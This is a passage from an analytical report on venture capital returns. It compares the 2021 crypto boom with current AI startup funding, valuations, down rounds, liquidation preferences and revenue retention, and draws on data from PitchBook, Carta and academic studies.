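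Cheap money clearly helped create the boom. Le names a long period of low interest rates and pandemic stimulus as a cause of the general rise in venture fundraising, and says crypto attracted money partly because investors were keen on new technology of any kind. When the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, safer investments became more attractive. The near-zero median IRRs in Carta's data also fit this explanation. Most venture funds of those years were not crypto specialists and probably had little money in the sector, so the 2021 vintage would not have been a good one even without Web3.

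But high interest rates don't explain everything that happened in crypto. Bitcoin rose strongly from January 2023, while rates were still high, and venture funding for crypto did not keep pace. Galaxy says that funding moved closely with bitcoin's price in the booms of 2017 and 2021 and that the link has since weakened. Its explanations for the weak funding include waning interest in games, NFTs and Web3, as well as interest rates and competition from AI. FTX's fraud and the shortage of token launches were also problems within crypto itself. Pension funds and endowments had largely stepped back from crypto funds by the time of The Block's report.

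The interest rate rises that made investors cautious also increased income at Circle, a crypto company. Circle earns most of its revenue from interest on the reserves that back its stablecoin.

Much of the collapse among Web3 startups does seem to have been specific to Web3, because investors lost interest in whole categories of product and have not returned to them. The case that any poor returns for fund investors are specific to Web3 is much weaker. No published figure shows that crypto funds of 2021 and 2022 have done worse than other venture funds of the same years, and over ten years crypto funds have done better. If the 2021 and 2022 crypto funds end up with poor returns, so will many funds that never bought a token.

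The boom left a lasting mark on crypto fundraising. Crypto funds raised $8.75 billion in 2025, the most since 2022, according to Galaxy. But only three new funds closed in the third quarter of 2026, the fewest in any quarter since 2019. Galaxy now attributes this partly to competition from AI and to investors' interest in the coming stock market listings of the largest AI companies, so money is moving away from crypto, the reverse of 2021.

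## How much money has gone into AI startups, and at what prices

AI startups have raised many times more than Web3 startups ever did, and US venture funds could not have supplied all of it. A few companies took most of the money, so the best-known totals are a poor guide to the startups a typical fund owns.

### Yearly totals

PitchBook labels companies by sector, and one company can carry several labels. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) counts all investment in US companies labeled "AI & machine learning" as AI investment.

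| Period | Invested in AI startups | Invested in all startups | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $121.2 billion | $358.6 billion | 34% |
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | $236.6 billion | 36% |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | $166.2 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | $215.2 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | $319.2 billion | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $355.9 billion | $412.7 billion | 86% |
| First nine months of 2026 | about $427 billion | $515.8 billion | 83% |

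The nine-month figures come from an industry newsletter article, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026), and appear to continue the same series. If PitchBook has not revised its first-half totals, AI startups received about $71 billion, or 69%, of the $103 billion invested in the third quarter, well below their share in the first half.

AI investment fell by 42% between 2021 and 2023 and did not pass its 2021 level until 2025. Up to 2024, AI's share of startup investment rose because investment in other startups fell, from $237 billion in 2021 to $99 billion in 2024. Since then, growth in AI investment has driven the share up.

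PitchBook's AI label covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the payment processor Stripe, the company credit card issuer Ramp, and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. PitchBook counts all the money these companies raise as AI investment, whatever they spend it on. Some of the growth since 2021 may therefore reflect ordinary software companies adding AI to their products. Fenwick, a law firm that works with startups, reports in *AI Startups Outpace the Market Again* (2025) that AI companies made up nearly 30% of seed and Series A deals in early 2025, compared with 15% in 2021.

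Other counts differ a good deal. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025. That is 37% more than PitchBook's figure for the same year. Crunchbase, another data company, also sorts companies by industry label, but its totals cover the whole world. It counted $102 billion for AI startups in the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of the $159 billion in total venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The total was 25% lower than in the second quarter, but AI's share was 14 percentage points higher than a year before. The accounting firm KPMG's worldwide total for the same quarter is about $12 billion higher than Crunchbase's, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in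 third quarter* (2026).

### The totals without the largest rounds

In the first quarter of 2026, investors put $195.6 billion into five US companies, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, seven rounds of $1 billion or more raised another $87.2 billion, including $65 billion for Anthropic. These twelve investments made up 69% of the money invested in US startups in the first half of the year.

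Without them, the first-half total drops from $412.7 billion to about $130 billion. Cyprus Mail (2025), reporting PitchBook's data, puts investment in the first half of 2025 at $162.8 billion. That period's two largest deals were a $40 billion round for OpenAI and Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of a stake in the data company Scale AI. Without those two, the total was about $108 billion, so the rest of the market grew by at least a fifth over the year.

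Most of that growth came from other large rounds. Stanford and colleagues report that rounds under $100 million made up 43.8% of investment in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. In dollars, that is about $94 billion, $106 billion and $51 billion. At an annual rate, investment in these smaller rounds has barely changed since 2024, while total investment has nearly quadrupled. Investment in startups outside AI was also flat, at about $58 billion in the first half of 2025 and $57 billion in the first half of 2026.

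Funding spread out somewhat in the third quarter. Crunchbase counted a record 27 companies worldwide with rounds of $1 billion or more, which together raised about a third of all funding. The two largest rounds, for the data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each. Half of the quarter's money went to companies founded in 2022 or later.

Published round sizes can also exaggerate how much new money a company received. Investors had already promised $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, and Stanford and colleagues note that many large rounds include earlier promises or arrive in instalments. The published valuation is usually based on the highest price in the round, and some investors may have paid less.

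### Who supplies the money

Startup investment in the first half of 2025 was 75.6% higher than a year earlier, but the money that US venture funds raised fell by 33.7%, to $26.6 billion. Investors blamed the fall in fundraising on the funds' recent poor performance and a lack of payouts.

Funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 2.7 times as much as in the first half of 2025, and startup investment was 2.5 times as high. The true rise in fundraising is probably smaller, because data companies often learn of funds long after the funds close.

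| Period | Raised by US venture funds | Number of funds | Startup investment per $1 raised by funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $166.7 billion | 1,611 | $2.2 |
| 2022 | $222.4 billion | 1,817 | $1.1 |
| 2023 | $111.1 billion | 1,444 | $1.5 |
| 2024 | $115.6 billion | 1,218 | $1.9 |
| 2025 | $74.9 billion | 907 | $4.3 |
| First half of 2026 | $72.4 billion | 405 | $5.7 |

The recovery in fundraising was concentrated in a few venture firms. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund raised 48% of the 2026 total. Established firms raised 89%, the highest share in a decade, while firms raising their first fund got $3.4 billion.

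From the start of 2021 to the middle of 2026, US venture funds raised about $763 billion and US startups received about $1,709 billion. Even if the funds had charged no fees and invested everything in US startups, they would have supplied only 45% of the money startups received. Some of the rest was venture money missing from the fundraising total, because PitchBook leaves out foreign funds and classes funds that specialise in fast-growing older companies as private equity, and because some funds were still spending money raised before 2021. A large part came from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and mutual funds.

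Nobody publishes an exact split between money from venture funds and money from other investors. PitchBook reports the total size of the rounds each kind of investor joined, so if a technology company puts $1 billion into a $65 billion round, PitchBook counts all $65 billion. Investors other than venture firms joined rounds worth $379.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 92% of all investment, but venture funds supplied part of that money.

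Corporate investors were also active in 2021, but they spread their money far more widely, joining 4,295 deals worth $176 billion, about half of all startup investment. In the first half of 2026 they joined 1,072 deals worth $330.1 billion, or 80% of the total. Stanford and colleagues think many corporations are keeping their cash to cover their own rising AI costs. PitchBook uses the term "crossover investors" for the hedge funds, mutual funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds that buy shares in both listed and private companies. In the first half of 2026, they joined rounds worth more than twice as much as in the whole of 2025, while the number of deals they joined fell to its lowest level since 2019.

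Startups also borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $41.7 billion in all of 2021, although $20 billion of the 2026 figure was a refinancing for SpaceX. PitchBook leaves these loans out of its investment totals unless a round mixes debt and shares. Borrowing lets existing shareholders avoid giving up more of the company, but lenders are paid before them if the company fails or is sold at a low price.

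### Why the source of the money matters

The historical studies link low returns to high fundraising by venture funds, and by that measure the current period hardly looks like a boom. Funds raised less in 2025 than in any year since 2019. If the pace of the first half of 2026 continues, they will raise about $145 billion this year, less than in 2021 or 2022.

The gap is wider if fundraising is compared with the size of the stock market, as Brown and colleagues do. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan estimates in the second-quarter *Venture Monitor* that stock market listings would have to raise over $200 billion in 2026 to match their 2021 share of the market's value. Listings raised $155 billion in 2021, so the market must be at least 29% larger now. Relative to the market, fundraising in 2026 is running about a third below its 2021 level.

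The historical pattern implies that 2022 was a bad year to commit money to venture funds, which may be right. It also implies that 2025 was a good year, but it is much less reliable for 2025 because fundraising is no longer a reasonable guide to how much money is competing for startups, as it was in the years that the studies cover. In 2025, investors put $4.30 into startups for every dollar that venture funds raised. Startup prices depend on everyone who bids for shares, and an offer from a chip maker or a sovereign wealth fund can raise the price of a round just as an offer from another venture fund can.

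Outside investors can also help venture funds. They joined 17% of the youngest startups' rounds in the first half of 2026 but 51% of rounds at the latest stage. A fund that buys early competes with them less often, and they may later fund the company's growth at a much higher price. If AI companies disappoint, the investors who bought at the highest prices will bear much of the loss.

Venture funds could be hurt if outside investors stop backing startups. A startup that expects a technology company or a hedge fund to fund its next round faces the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, even if venture funds still have cash. Stanford and colleagues expect crossover investors' interest in private companies to depend on how the large AI listings perform in the stock market.

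### What investors pay

Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. PitchBook's median prices for 2026 are pre-money valuations, meaning the company's value before the new money goes in.

| Round | AI startups | Other startups | AI price relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 times |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 times |
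| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 times |
| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million | 6.6 times |

The last row compares very different companies, since the AI group includes some of the largest private companies in the world. The gap at Series A and B is a better measure of how much more investors pay for AI startups.

Startups outside AI are also expensive. Before adjusting for inflation, they now raise Series A and B rounds at valuations about 30% above the medians for all startups in 2021, the height of the last boom. Those 2021 medians were about $34 million for Series A and $103 million for Series B, based on PitchBook's current medians for all startups, which are 89.9% and 83.3% higher.

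Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, reports valuations for startups that use Carta's software to track their shareholders. In the six months to July 2026, the median valuation across more than 1,000 rounds by software companies was $24.3 million at seed, $80 million at Series A and $191 million at Series B. These appear to be post-money valuations, which are slightly higher than pre-money ones. Walker does not separate AI companies but thinks they probably make up at least half of the sample.

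Prices have risen fastest for the most expensive startups. The 95th-percentile valuation for seed startups rose from $25.8 million in 2017 to $49.9 million in the second quarter of 2021, $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $200.4 million in the second quarter of 2026. The median software startup is now valued at about what the 95th-percentile seed startup was in 2017.

Very large venture funds help explain this. Stanford and colleagues point out that such funds can afford high prices for the youngest companies. A $30 million investment at a $200 million valuation buys 15% of a startup. The investment is 0.6% of a $5 billion fund, which can easily write it off, but 30% of a $100 million fund. Small funds must therefore pay the prices larger rivals set or look for startups those rivals ignore.

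These medians leave out startups that fail to raise money. Dominguez summarises an analysis by the investor Nnamdi Iregbulem, who estimated the value of all active seed-stage startups, including those that had not raised recently. New seed rounds were priced at ten times the value of the median existing seed startup. An older fund's holdings may therefore not have risen in value along with the prices of new rounds.

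#### Revenue multiples

Investors often judge a valuation by dividing it by a company's annual revenue. Walker quotes an investor who turned down a startup with $1.5 million in recurring revenue that expected $5 million the next year, because those figures were no longer good enough for a Series A. At Carta's median Series A valuation of $80 million, that startup would have been valued at 53 times its current revenue and 16 times its expected revenue for the next year.

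Growth can quickly make such a price look reasonable. If a company sells shares at 50 times revenue and then triples its revenue two years in a row, the original price is less than six times its new revenue. If revenue grows by 30% a year instead, the original price is still about 30 times revenue after two years. Investors who pay a high multiple are therefore expecting fast growth and assuming that customers will keep paying.

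#### Higher valuations in less time

Startups now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time than before but use 74% more capital, according to PitchBook data that Garfinkle reports. For example, a startup that would once have needed ten years and $500 million would now need two years and $870 million, so it would have to raise money almost nine times as fast.

As a result, investors have fewer years of sales to examine before they set a price, and companies that spend quickly need their next round sooner. Stanford and colleagues warn that AI companies now have little time between rounds to grow into their valuations. But the median AI startup that raised another round in 2026 did so at 2.2 times its previous valuation, compared with 1.6 times for other startups.

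### Are the prices justified?

Davis Treybig, a partner at the venture firm Innovation Endeavors, defends heavy investment in AI by pointing to how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown. Treybig argues that if there is even a chance of similar progress in robotics, protein folding or video, many people will want to invest a lot of money. Kyle Stanford, who leads PitchBook's research on US venture capital, stresses the size of the market, telling Fortune (2025) that companies can adopt AI quickly and easily and that it is becoming part of every industry rather than a separate industry.

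At Series A, an AI startup costs 1.9 times as much as another startup. By a rough calculation, its expected value has to grow about 9.5% a year faster for the two to earn the same return over seven years. That is a modest requirement if AI startups grow as quickly as their supporters believe. But expected value includes the chance of failure, so rapid growth at the successful companies is not enough by itself.

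Emily Zheng of PitchBook disagrees, arguing that higher valuations make profitable exits harder, that AI is expensive to run, and that AI companies have borrowed heavily while data-centre construction is likely to slow. Walker expects a few of the startups with very high seed valuations to prove worth the price and most to fall short, but that would be true of almost any group of startups. Returns depend on whether the successes are now large enough to cover prices at the top of the seed market, which have nearly tripled in a year.

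Stanford and colleagues make a stronger argument, which holds even if AI succeeds. A few companies will earn most of the returns, so investors who pay high prices for a wide range of AI startups will lose money on many of them. Suppose twenty startups compete for a market that will support one winner worth $20 billion. Before anyone knows which will win, the group is worth at most $20 billion, or an average of $1 billion each. If each startup's investors believe it has a one-in-ten chance, they will value it at $2 billion, which brings the group's total valuation to $40 billion. Even if the technology works and the winner is worth $20 billion, investors as a group will have paid twice what their shares were worth.

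Whether this has happened depends on how many AI startups compete with one another, and we can't tell that from valuations alone. Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price above a reasonable estimate of future cash flows, and they judge each part of the AI industry separately. They find current prices best supported at the large listed companies that supply AI infrastructure, such as Nvidia, which sold $81.6 billion of products in a single quarter. The segments they consider most like a bubble include highly valued private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. Venture funds mostly invest in private companies, so they hold far more of the doubtful segments than of the well-supported one.

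## Falling valuations as a warning sign

In a down round, a startup sells shares at a lower price than in its previous round. Many investors who worry about high startup prices treat a rise in down rounds as a warning that venture funds will do badly. A down round lowers the value of a fund's holdings, but often long after the startup lost value, and some startups that lose most of their value never have one.

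### What happens in a down round

Suppose a startup has 10 million shares. Founders and employees own 6 million, Series A investors own 2 million bought at $2 each, and Series B investors own 2 million bought at $10 each. The Series B price gives a post-money valuation of $100 million. Two years later the startup needs another $10 million, but new investors value it at only $40 million before their investment. They pay $4 a share and receive 2.5 million new shares.

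The Series B investors have lost 60% on paper. The Series A investors' shares are still worth twice what they paid, but a fund that valued those shares at the Series B price must cut their estimated value from $20 million to $8 million. The older shareholders also own a smaller part of the company (dilution). The new investors get 20% of the company for their $10 million, compared with 9% at the old price.

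Startup investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. One such right, anti-dilution protection, lets investors convert their preferred shares into extra common shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price. The usual formula, the weighted average, moves the price used for conversion part of the way towards the new share price. For example, a company with 10 million shares sold preferred shares at $10 each and now raises $10 million at $4 a share. The $10 million would have bought 1 million shares at the old price but buys 2.5 million at the new one, so the conversion price falls to $10 × (10 + 1) / (10 + 2.5) = $8.80. Under the harsher full ratchet, it falls to $4, however small the new round is.

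| Share of the company | Before | After, no protection | After, weighted average | After, full ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | 60% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
| Series A investors | 20% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Series B investors | 20% | 16% | 18% | 32% |
| New investors | | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The Series A investors get no adjustment because they paid less than $4. The full ratchet protects the investors who paid the most, at the expense of founders and funds that invested early. In practice, new investors usually insist on their full 20%, which pushes the price below $4 and costs founders and early funds even more.

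### Who gets paid first

Preferred shares normally also carry a liquidation preference. When someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can either take back what they paid before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take a proportional part of the price. They choose whichever is worth more. New investors in a down round often demand to be paid before all other shareholders.

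The next table shows the same startup being sold after its down round. The newest investors are paid first, then Series B, then Series A, and no investor has anti-dilution protection.

| | Paid in | Sale at $25 million | Sale at $60 million | Sale at $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Series B investors | $20 million | $15 million | $20 million | $32 million |
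| Series A investors | $4 million | $0 | $7.5 million | $32 million |
| Founders and employees | | $0 | $22.5 million | $96 million |

At an exit value of $200 million, all investors convert to common stock and every share is worth $16. At $60 million, a Series B share is worth $10 and a Series A share $3.75. At $25 million, the fund that bought earliest and at the lowest price gets nothing.

A stock market listing works differently. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares automatically, so the preference disappears unless the contract provides otherwise.

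### Why a headline valuation can be too high

A post-money valuation multiplies the newest share price by the total number of shares, so it counts a founder's common share as worth the same as a new preferred share with a money-back promise. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the resulting error for 135 US unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported valuations were on average 48% above estimated fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double.

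According to a 2017 draft of the study, the researchers and a team of lawyers read the certificates of incorporation, which define the rights of each class of shares. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their shares. They modelled the company's value as a random path, with volatility of 90% a year and an average of four years until exit, and calculated what each class would receive at every possible exit value. They took the company's fair value to be the starting value at which the newest shares are worth exactly what their buyers paid.

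A headline valuation can exceed fair value even under ordinary terms. In the model, a company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, with a plain money-back preference, has a fair value of about $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. Part of the gap comes from counting shares set aside for future employees, which nobody owns yet. If the newest investors are instead promised twice their money back in a sale, the headline valuation is 94% too high.

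The payments company Square is a rough test of the model. Its 2014 round implied a valuation of $6 billion, while the model put its fair value at $2.2 billion. Square listed thirteen months later at $9 a share, down from $15.46 in the 2014 round. The listing price valued the company at $2.66 billion before the new money. The 2014 investors' contract guaranteed them $18.56 a share in a listing, so they received another $93 million of shares.

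The median overstatement was 37% in the draft, but it ranged from 23% to 48% as Gornall and Strebulaev changed their assumptions about how often companies list, how long they wait and who can block a listing. The method also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, so it can't detect a boom in which they are all overpaying.

Generous terms can also hide a down round completely. In August 2008, after three failed launches, SpaceX raised money at $3.88 a share, up from $3.00 the year before. If the company were sold, the new investors would get twice their money back before other shareholders were paid. The headline valuation rose 36%, while the fair value estimated by the model fell 67%. An investor who spotted the hidden fall and sold would have missed a very large gain, because SpaceX listed in 2026 at $1.7 trillion, according to NVCA.

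Deal terms probably distort valuations less now than in 2008. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that liquidation preferences and participation rights, which let investors take their money back and then share in the rest, were near multi-year lows in the first quarter of 2026. That fits a market in which founders of popular AI companies can refuse harsh terms.

### Why the fall shows up late

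A startup normally gets a new valuation only when it raises money, so one with enough cash can avoid a down round for years by cutting costs. If it does need money, it can sell more shares to its existing investors at the old price, or accept harsher terms to keep its headline valuation up, as SpaceX did.

At the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022, according to NVCA. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026) reports that the average unicorn valuation is more than two and a half years old, and estimates that over a quarter of unicorns are no longer worth $1 billion. Yet PitchBook estimates that all 857 unicorns together were worth $4.4 trillion, only slightly less than the $4.7 trillion implied by their last prices, because the ten largest make up more than half of the value and their prices are recent.

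Some employees and early investors in private companies sell their shares to others in secondary sales. Prices in these sales fell much earlier than the official ones. According to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026), shares of companies that last raised money in 2021 traded on the platform Forge at a median discount of 59.1% to that year's price. The discount was 54.1% for companies that last raised in 2022, 4.7% for 2025 and zero for 2026.

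Those discounts exaggerate the fall for the average 2021 startup because they cover only companies that have not raised money since, which leaves out the successful ones. Buyers also get little information about the company and often receive common shares, which Gornall and Strebulaev's work suggests were worth less than the headline price from the start. But Capital One, a bank, got a similar discount when it bought all of Brex, which issues company credit cards. It paid $5.2 billion, 58% below Brex's peak valuation of $12.3 billion.

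### What managers report while they raise a new fund

Fund managers have a reason to value their holdings optimistically when they are raising a new fund. Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, studied 450 US venture funds and 425 buyout funds of the 1993 to 2009 vintages. Each quarter they ranked every fund against others of its vintage. Venture managers whose current fund was in the top quartile raised another fund at 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom quartile.

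A fund's rank tended to peak around the time its manager raised the next fund, and then to slip. One harmless explanation is that a manager who has just sold a company profitably has a good moment to raise money, and the rest of the portfolio may be only average. Consistent with this, the peaks were largest for funds that had already paid out a lot of cash. But small, young managers without a strong record also had peaks when they had paid out little, and they wrote down their holdings more often and by more after raising the new fund. Barber and Yasuda interpret this as evidence that some of them inflate the values of their holdings.

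The evidence is weaker for venture funds than for buyout funds. Barber and Yasuda calculated what an investor would have earned by buying into the older fund at its reported value during fundraising and holding it to the end. Returns were lower than for purchases at other times for both types of fund, but the difference was statistically significant only for buyout funds.

Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, also found that some poor performers inflate their valuations while fundraising, but that these managers are less likely to raise another fund. The best performers seem to understate their valuations. According to a 2018 summary of the work, which covers 2,071 buyout and venture funds, cautious valuations and cash payouts improved a manager's chances of raising another fund more than good performance relative to the stock market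 did. When managers failed to raise another fund, their existing fund's performance fell late in its life, as if the earlier valuations had been too high. These results suggest that investors discount optimistic reports.

A researcher writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) found no inflated values at the level of individual deals, and suggested instead that managers hurry to invest their leftover money before they raise the next fund.

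Inflated values therefore seem to be a problem among weaker managers, and they seem to cause less delay than the long gaps between rounds. They should matter even less in 2026, because established firms are raising nearly all the money. Managers' wish for good figures can still affect when they invest. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* says managers held on to their cash after 2022 partly because they did not want to ask investors to back a new fund without price rises to show.

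### How common down rounds have been

Down rounds were rare in 2021, when prices were rising almost everywhere. They became common after valuations fell in 2022, and two data companies disagree about when down rounds peaked.

| Period | Carta: down rounds | PitchBook: down rounds | PitchBook: down and flat rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% at the peak | | |
| 2024 | | about 15% | |
| 2025 to mid-August | | 15.9% | |
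| 2025, whole year | under 14% in the last quarter | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.4% | | |
| Mid-2026 | | | 13.1% |

Carta considers 11.4% normal because it matches the levels of 2019 and 2020. However, PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026) says the share of down and flat rounds was still higher than before the pandemic. That combined share, 13.1%, is the lowest since 2022.

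Fenwick's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* reports that the share of down rounds at Series C and later rose from 16% to over 28% in the third quarter of 2025, while early-stage valuations climbed.

*Startup down rounds are at a 10 year high* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that 29.3% of down rounds in the first part of 2025 were in PitchBook's AI category. No source gives AI's share of all rounds on the same basis, which we would need to tell whether AI startups were more likely than others to have a down round. If that share was also around 30%, as Fenwick's count of seed and Series A deals for early 2025 suggests, an AI startup was about as likely as any other to have a down round that year, even though the typical AI startup's valuation was rising faster.

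These percentages cover only companies that raised money. They exclude startups that closed, lived on their savings, or went public below their last private price, as 14 of the 17 unicorns that listed in 2025 did. The payments company Chime, for example, listed at $9.1 billion after a private valuation of $25 billion.

The percentages also compare each round only with the one before. A startup valued at $100 million in 2021, $40 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2026 is counted as having an up round in 2026, though its 2021 investors have lost at least half their money on paper. This explains part of the recent improvement. Carta notes that many startups have now raised several rounds since valuations began to fall, so their newest price is no longer compared with the one from 2021.

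### Airtable

Airtable makes software that combines a spreadsheet with a database. In December 2021 it raised $735 million at a valuation of $11.7 billion, or $187.28 a share. SaaStr (2026), a trade blog, puts that valuation at 75 times Airtable's yearly recurring revenue of $156 million. In August 2026 Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys technology firms and tries to make them more profitable, agreed to buy Airtable.

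Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Airtable, puts the value of the company's shares at about $2.25 billion, an 81% fall from $11.7 billion. Reports gave the price as $1.285 billion, which implies an 89% fall, but that figure is an enterprise value, which leaves out the company's cash. SiliconANGLE pointed out that $1.285 billion is less than the roughly $1.4 billion Airtable had raised, but shareholders are due to receive considerably more than $1.4 billion in total.

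SaaStr reports that the business has recurring revenue of about $480 million, growing by more than 20% a year, and generates over $100 million a year in cash. Revenue tripled while the value of the shares dropped from 75 times revenue to less than five, so the investors of 2021 were right to expect growth but paid far too much for it.

Their losses depend on the order of payment. At $187.28 a share, the $735 million bought about 6.3% of the company. If those investors convert to common shares, they collect roughly $140 million, or 19 cents for each dollar. If they have an ordinary money-back preference, they recover the whole $735 million but earn nothing on it. That leaves at most $26 a share for everybody else, based on the number of shares in 2021. Reports of the sale don't give Airtable's terms, but preferences of this kind are standard. The funds that invested early, and that may have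 reported their shares at close to $187 in 2021, could bear most of the drop in value, though those that bought at a low enough price will still make a profit.

Airtable's last funding round was in 2021, so it never added to the count of down rounds, which peaked in 2023 in Carta's data. Its official valuation stayed at $11.7 billion until the day it agreed to sell for a fifth of that.

### Does the warning come in time?

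In the last cycle, down rounds lagged the fall in venture returns. They peaked in 2023 in Carta's data, near the end of the venture industry's seven quarters of negative returns. In PitchBook's data they peaked in 2024 or 2025, after returns had recovered. When PitchBook reported the highest share of down rounds in a decade, in August 2025, the median fund value in Carta's data had been recovering for about a year. Falling share prices of listed technology companies and falling secondary prices were both earlier signals.

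Cash payouts come later than estimates, so down rounds could still predict what investors eventually receive. A startup that sells shares cheaply is less likely to make up for a fund's failures. But a low share of down rounds is weak evidence that returns will be good, because the share was also low in 2021, just before one of the weaker vintages on record so far. Falling prices also help funds that still have money to invest, as they helped the 2018 crypto funds.

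A proper test would need the price and terms of every round since at least the 1990s, including what happened to startups that stopped raising money. Researchers would have to match these records to the funds that held the startups and to the cash those funds paid out. They could then test whether the share of down rounds in a vintage's early years predicts its final PME, after controlling for fundraising and the level of the stock market. Even good data would leave a wide margin of error, because down rounds have surged only a few times, after the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2022.

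It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on funds, but Gornall and Strebulaev ran a similar one on companies. Of their 135 unicorns, 44 had exited by August 2017. Among the fifth of these with the worst exits relative to their last valuation, headline valuations had been 79% too high on average, compared with 43% for the fifth with the best exits. This suggests that struggling companies accept terms generous to investors to keep their price up, and that the terms of a round may be a better early warning than its price.

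## Revenue retention as a warning sign

Revenue retention measures whether a startup's customers keep paying from month to month or year to year, so it can reveal trouble long before a down round does. It matters most when investors pay high multiples of revenue, as they do for AI startups.

### Gross and net retention

Net and gross revenue retention both start from recurring revenue, the money a company expects to receive again each period, mostly from subscriptions. Stripe, which sells billing software, explains the usual way to calculate them in its guide *Net revenue retention vs gross revenue retention*.

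- Gross retention = (starting revenue − cancellations − downgrades) / starting revenue
- Net retention = (starting revenue − cancellations − downgrades + upgrades) / starting revenue

Suppose a startup's customers pay $100 a month in January. Over the next year, the startup loses $20 of that to cancellations and $5 to downgrades, and gains $30 from other customers' upgrades. Gross retention is (100 − 20 − 5) / 100, or 75%. Net retention is 105%.

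If the startup also signs new customers worth $200 a month, its monthly revenue rises from $100 to $305. An investor who looks only at total revenue sees it triple. Without the new customers, revenue would be $105, and without the upgrades as well, it would be $75.

Rapid growth can hide poor retention for a year or two. The next table compares two hypothetical startups that each begin with $10 million of annual revenue and sign $25 million of new business every year. One has a net retention rate of 82%, the 2025 median for business software, and the other has 48%, the 2025 median for AI companies. Both medians come from the largest data set described below.

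| Yearly revenue | Net retention of 82% | Net retention of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | $10 million |
| After 1 year | $33 million | $30 million |
| After 2 years | $52 million | $39 million |
| After 3 years | $68 million | $44 million |
| After 5 years | $91 million | $47 million |

Both startups roughly triple their revenue in the first year. After that, the second has to replace more than half its revenue each year and soon stops growing. Revenue levels off at yearly new business divided by (1 − net retention), which is $48 million for the second startup and $139 million for the first.

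### AI products compared with other software

The most detailed figures come from Poyar's *The AI churn wave*, written for ChartMogul, which sells subscription-tracking software. Poyar used AI to sort 3,500 software companies by their website text into about 2,700 that sell to businesses, 600 that sell to consumers and 200 built around AI. The retention rates are for 2025 and cover companies with at least $250,000 in annual recurring revenue.

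| Type of company | Gross retention | Net retention |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | | 82% |
| Consumer software | | 49% |
| AI companies, all | 40% | 48% |
| AI products above $250 a month | 70% | 85% |
| AI products at $50 to $249 a month | 45% | 61% |
| AI products under $50 a month | 23% | 32% |

Annual gross retention of 23% means losing about 11.5% of revenue every month. AI products that cost more than $250 a month retain revenue about as well as ordinary business software. Retention for the cheapest AI products is about 20 points lower than for either business or consumer software, so their low price explains only part of the problem. Poyar suggests that sellers ask for payment sooner because every use of an AI product costs them money, so many people pay for what is really a trial.

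Comparing 48% with 82% is misleading as a measure of AI against ordinary software, because the AI group mixes consumer and business products. The AI group is also small, and dividing 200 companies by price leaves few at each price level. The median gross retention rate at AI companies rose from 27% in January to 40% in September, perhaps because customers who were only curious had already left.

A smaller survey, published by SuccessCoaching, which trains the staff who look after software customers, did not find lower gross retention among AI companies. *IV. The Proof* gives 87% for companies that are built on AI or have added it to their products, against 85% for companies that are only interested in AI. The first group had only 36 companies, and including older firms that added AI probably raised its average. Net retention was weaker, at 100%. SuccessCoaching's *III. The Evidence* attributes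 this, as an inference, to per-user pricing, because a customer that needs fewer employees after adopting AI also needs fewer accounts.

Ordinary software has also become an easier benchmark to meet. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that, in a survey by the research firm Benchmarkit, median gross revenue retention at private business software companies fell four percentage points in 2025.

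#### Customers of the large AI developers

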